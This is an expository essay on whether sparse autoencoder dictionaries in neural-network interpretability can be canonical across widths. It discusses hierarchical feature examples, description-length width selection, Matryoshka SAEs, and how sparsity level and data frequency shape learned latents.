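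In Network B, counting connections to the next layer favours the principal components, because only the first of them affects the sum, while both d₁ and d₂ do. This is the right answer, since Network B computes with only one quantity. The dictionary with the fewest active latents therefore also has the fewest connections in Network A, but not in Network B. For a trained network, an analyst could compare an SAE's dictionary in this way with others of the same width, sparsity and error. If one dictionary did best on both counts across many layers, that would be evidence for a basis that the network itself uses, which neither a low reconstruction error nor a successful ablation can provide.

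## Whether "canonical" should be relative to dictionary size

A persistence test counts it against a latent if no wider dictionary contains a match for it. That is fair only if one list of features should serve every width. An analyst could instead hold that each width has its own right dictionary, much as a map at each scale has its own right level of detail. There are four positions on this:

- On the absolute view, the network has one finite list of features, and a dictionary with too few latents is a partial or distorted copy of it. This requires activations to be sums of features from a fixed list, as Peng and colleagues assume.
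- On the size-relative view, every width has its own best dictionary and no width is privileged. This requires a single best dictionary at each width, but no list behind them.
- On the nested view, what is canonical is the order in which features enter as the dictionary grows. This requires features to stay once they have entered. The recovery principle implies a version in which common features enter first.
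- On the pragmatic view, width should suit the task. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for tasks such as probing, unlearning and steering. This requires only a way to measure success at the task. They call the choice of width subjective and acknowledge that their methods don't reveal which width a task needs.

The absolute and nested views can both be true, since a fixed list of features can also have an order. But if wider dictionaries keep tiling curved features more finely, no width would complete the list, so the absolute view would fail. The nested view could still hold for the features that aren't curved, which could enter in a fixed order.

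### Animals, dogs and poodles

Suppose every text in a sample mentions one animal. Half of the animals are dogs, and half of the dogs are poodles. The network has features for "animal", "dog" and "poodle", with perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when present. A text about a poodle therefore activates all three. If an SAE can activate only one latent per text, these dictionaries have the lowest error:

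| Latents | What each latent responds to | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All animals | 0.34 |
| 2 | Animals other than dogs; dogs | 0.11 |
| 3 | Animals other than dogs; dogs other than poodles; poodles | 0 |

On the size-relative view, all three dictionaries are successes, because each is the only one that reaches the lowest error at its width. On the absolute view, the widest one is a failure because none of its latents responds to animals in general or to dogs in general, even though it has as many latents as there are features.

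This is also a failure under the nested view, because the latent for all animals disappears at the second width and the latent for all dogs disappears at the third. Comparing directions would miss this failure, because the single latent in the smallest dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the next dictionary's "dogs" latent and 0.81 with its "animals other than dogs" latent. Both similarities exceed the usual threshold of 0.7, although neither of those two latents is active for every animal. A test of nesting in a hierarchy should therefore compare when latents are active.

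On the pragmatic view, a dictionary succeeds if it has a latent suited to the task. In this example, someone monitoring for dogs should use two latents, and someone monitoring for poodles needs three.

If the SAE can activate up to three latents and the three strengths vary independently, the sparsest exact dictionary with three latents has one latent that is active for all animals, one for all dogs and one for all poodles. This is a success on the absolute view. It also removes the pragmatic reason to keep the narrower dictionaries, because one dictionary serves all three tasks. The case for choosing a width to suit the task may therefore come partly from allowing too few active latents.

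### Why a best dictionary at each width is not enough

At any width, some dictionary has the lowest error, even on the round Gaussian cloud, which has no features to find. Calling a dictionary canonical for its size is therefore informative only if the best dictionary of that size is unique, and it may not be. In the animal example with equal strengths, the lowest error for two latents that can both be active is 0.09. Many pairs of directions reach it, because the data determine the best plane but not the axes within it.

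A unique best dictionary at each width isn't enough either. In the earlier regression example, the best straight line is x − 1/6 and the best quadratic is x². Each fit is unique, but the coefficient of x falls from 1 to 0 when we add the quadratic term. Similarly, if the best dictionary of 4,096 latents shared no latents with the best dictionary of 4,097, we would learn little about the network from either one.

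So the best dictionaries at neighbouring widths should also share most of their latents. But uniqueness and this kind of nesting don't together show that a dictionary contains the right units, because PCA has both whenever the variances differ. Its best m directions are unique and include its best m − 1, yet on the two-line cloud its first component lies halfway between the two features.

### Choosing the width by description length

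If the data determined the right width, there would be no need to make "canonical" relative to it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Suppose a sender transmits activations to a receiver who already has the dictionary. For each input, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With k active latents out of m, and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

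k (B + log₂ m)

bits. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits, so the total can be lowest at an intermediate width.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for this case because they multiply the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description of the three, but it is the only one that loses information.

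Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had an intermediate width, and its latents resembled pen strokes. Latents in wider dictionaries looked more like whole digits, and those in narrower ones looked more like small fragments. This shows that description length can select a width in real data, but the data were images rather than a network's activations.

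The method requires the analyst to choose an error tolerance. For Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, again with 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 788 bits for the SAE with 3,072 latents, which has an error of 1.89, and 1,035 bits for the one with 98,304, which has an error of 1.14. Of these SAEs that meet a given tolerance, the narrowest always has the shortest description. An analyst who accepts an error of 1.9 would therefore choose 3,072 latents, one who accepts 1.5 would choose 12,288, and one who accepts 1.2 would choose 98,304. Adjusting the sparsity level so that every width had the same error would be a fairer test, but the analyst would still have to choose that error.

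*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) raises the related objection that the method can't be used to choose the sparsity level at a fixed width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing the sparsity changes the error.

The result also depends on the code that the sender uses. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and 10% mention a dog, and the sender reports only which latents are active. If the sender reports each latent separately, one that is active on a share p of texts takes, on average,

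H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per text. A dictionary with one latent for dogs and another for all other animals takes 2H(0.1) = 0.94 bits. A dictionary with latents for all animals and all dogs takes H(0.2) + H(0.1) = 1.19 bits. The shorter description therefore comes from the dictionary without a general "animal" latent.

But the sender could first report whether there is an animal and, only if there is one, report whether it is a dog. The second dictionary's code then takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) = 0.92 bits, which makes it the shorter one. Ayonrinde and colleagues present this as an advantage of matching the SAE's design to the hierarchy in the data. It also means that an analyst can't use description length to determine whether a hierarchy is real without first deciding whether the code may use one.

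### A minimal set of features

Another option is to define the right width as the smallest one that works. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) proves a uniqueness theorem that doesn't assume a known number of features. Under certain conditions, the activations have a minimal set of features, and any other exact description that meets the same conditions must either match this set closely or split its features into groups of latents. If the theorem covered real networks, it would support the absolute view, because wider dictionaries would only subdivide one fixed set of features.

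The theorem requires that few features are active at once, that each has a substantial average strength when active, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that they rarely occur together. The last condition is the most restrictive. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other particular feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, the share must be far below 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to hierarchical features such as "poodle" and "dog", because every text about a poodle is also about a dog.

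Chen and colleagues tested the limit by training SAEs on artificial data with 256 features, for which 1/√n is about 6%. The SAEs recovered a sharply lower share of the features as co-occurrence approached that value. This suggests that the condition matters for training as well as for the proof, at least for their algorithm.

The conditions also seem to rule out most splitting. Pieces of a feature that point in similar directions violate the requirement that features be nearly perpendicular, and pieces that are active together violate the limit on co-occurrence. Split latents in the wide dictionaries analysts train often have similar directions, so the theorem doesn't show that these dictionaries reduce to a minimal set.

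### Nesting imposed by training

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first m latents of the next. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train all of them together by minimising

Σ ‖f − f̂ₘ‖²

where f̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over a list of sizes that the analyst either fixes or samples at random during training. The early latents have to reconstruct every activation without help, which pushes them towards general features. The later latents can then specialise.

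Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. On artificial data with a tree of features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped responding when a child was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent stayed active. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstruction.

Finding nested dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE is not evidence for the nested view. The first thousand latents are part of the first two thousand by construction, so they would all persist in the larger dictionary even if the SAE had been trained on isotropic Gaussian data.

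The nested loss can even favour a broad latent that corresponds to no feature. Suppose the two features in the two-line cloud are equally common, with an average squared strength of 1. The nested dictionaries have one and two latents, and only one latent can be active at a time. If the latents match the two features, the full dictionary has no error, but the first latent alone misses half of the inputs, so the total loss is 0.5. If the first latent instead lies halfway between the lines, the second is never active and each dictionary has an error of 0.2, so the total loss is 0.4. A larger first dictionary would force less merging, but the analyst chooses its size.

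Better evidence would come from training ordinary SAEs separately at each size and checking whether their latents match those of the nested dictionaries. One could also train Matryoshka SAEs with different lists of sizes and check whether features enter in the same order. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across runs or sparsity levels. Bussmann and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy from nesting, as we would expect if the best dictionaries were already nested. This is weak evidence, though, because very different dictionaries can have almost the same error.

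### The wrong sparsity level gives the wrong latents

The best dictionary at a given width also depends on how many latents can be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this using artificial data containing 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of them active on an average input. Some pairs of features tended to occur together and others tended not to. SAEs with an average of 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

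Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true features and allowed it five active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features together. They also prove, in a simple model, that when too few latents can be active, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

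This example is a serious problem for the size-relative view. A correct dictionary with 50 latents exists, but the best dictionary with 50 latents and five active is a different one, and repeated training runs might well all produce that one. Being the best dictionary for the analyst's settings therefore isn't enough to make a dictionary canonical.

The right sparsity level depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same data, the latents were cleanest with about 7.6 active, the average number active among the 25 most common features. This may explain why Peng and colleagues usually found more persistence when their narrower SAEs had fewer active latents. Comparing widths at a fixed k could make features look less stable than they are.

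In a real network, nobody knows how many latents should be active on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating this number from the average absolute cosine similarity between latents in the same dictionary, because mixing the same features into several latents makes their directions more alike. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200. The SAEs also detected concepts best at around 200. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so they may contain many latents that mix features.

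The estimate is better at ruling out levels that are far too low than at finding the right one. On one Gemma layer, the average similarity stayed close to its minimum over a wide range. On another, a level of 750 active latents seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The method also assumes that similar directions result from mixing, but a network might store related features in similar directions. Success at detecting concepts adds only limited support, because SAEs with random directions can also do well at it.

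### Dependence on the data

The frequency of features in the training text also affects the best dictionary. This doesn't count against a canonical basis if it changes only which features the dictionary includes, because narrow SAEs trained on different texts could still learn subsets of the same features. On the nested view, the data would determine the order in which features enter the dictionary as it grows. Within a hierarchy, that order can't reverse, because every mention of a dog is also a mention of an animal.

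Dependence on the data's frequencies is a problem if changing them changes the latents themselves. In the animal example with two latents and only one active at a time, the best dictionary has a latent for all dogs when a quarter of the texts are about poodles. If half of the texts are about poodles, a quarter about other dogs and a quarter about other animals, the best dictionary has one latent for poodles and one for everything else, so the "dog" latent disappears even though the network is the same. If the SAE has three latents that can all be active at once, and strengths vary independently, it can represent animals, dogs and poodles at either frequency.

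Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar effect in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four gained some of its direction, and when it tended to be absent while the others were present, they gained some of the opposite direction. With an average of two active latents, the SAE learned the correct directions.

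This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the true features. An analyst could change how often each kind of text appears in the SAE's training sample, retrain the SAE, and check whether the latents themselves change or only which ones the dictionary includes. PCA would generally fail this test even though its dictionaries are nested. If an SAE's latents passed at several widths, it would be reasonable to think that every width draws on the same list of features, and that width and data determine how much of it a dictionary includes. The order of the list would still depend on a choice of text, and the least arbitrary choice is the network's own training text.
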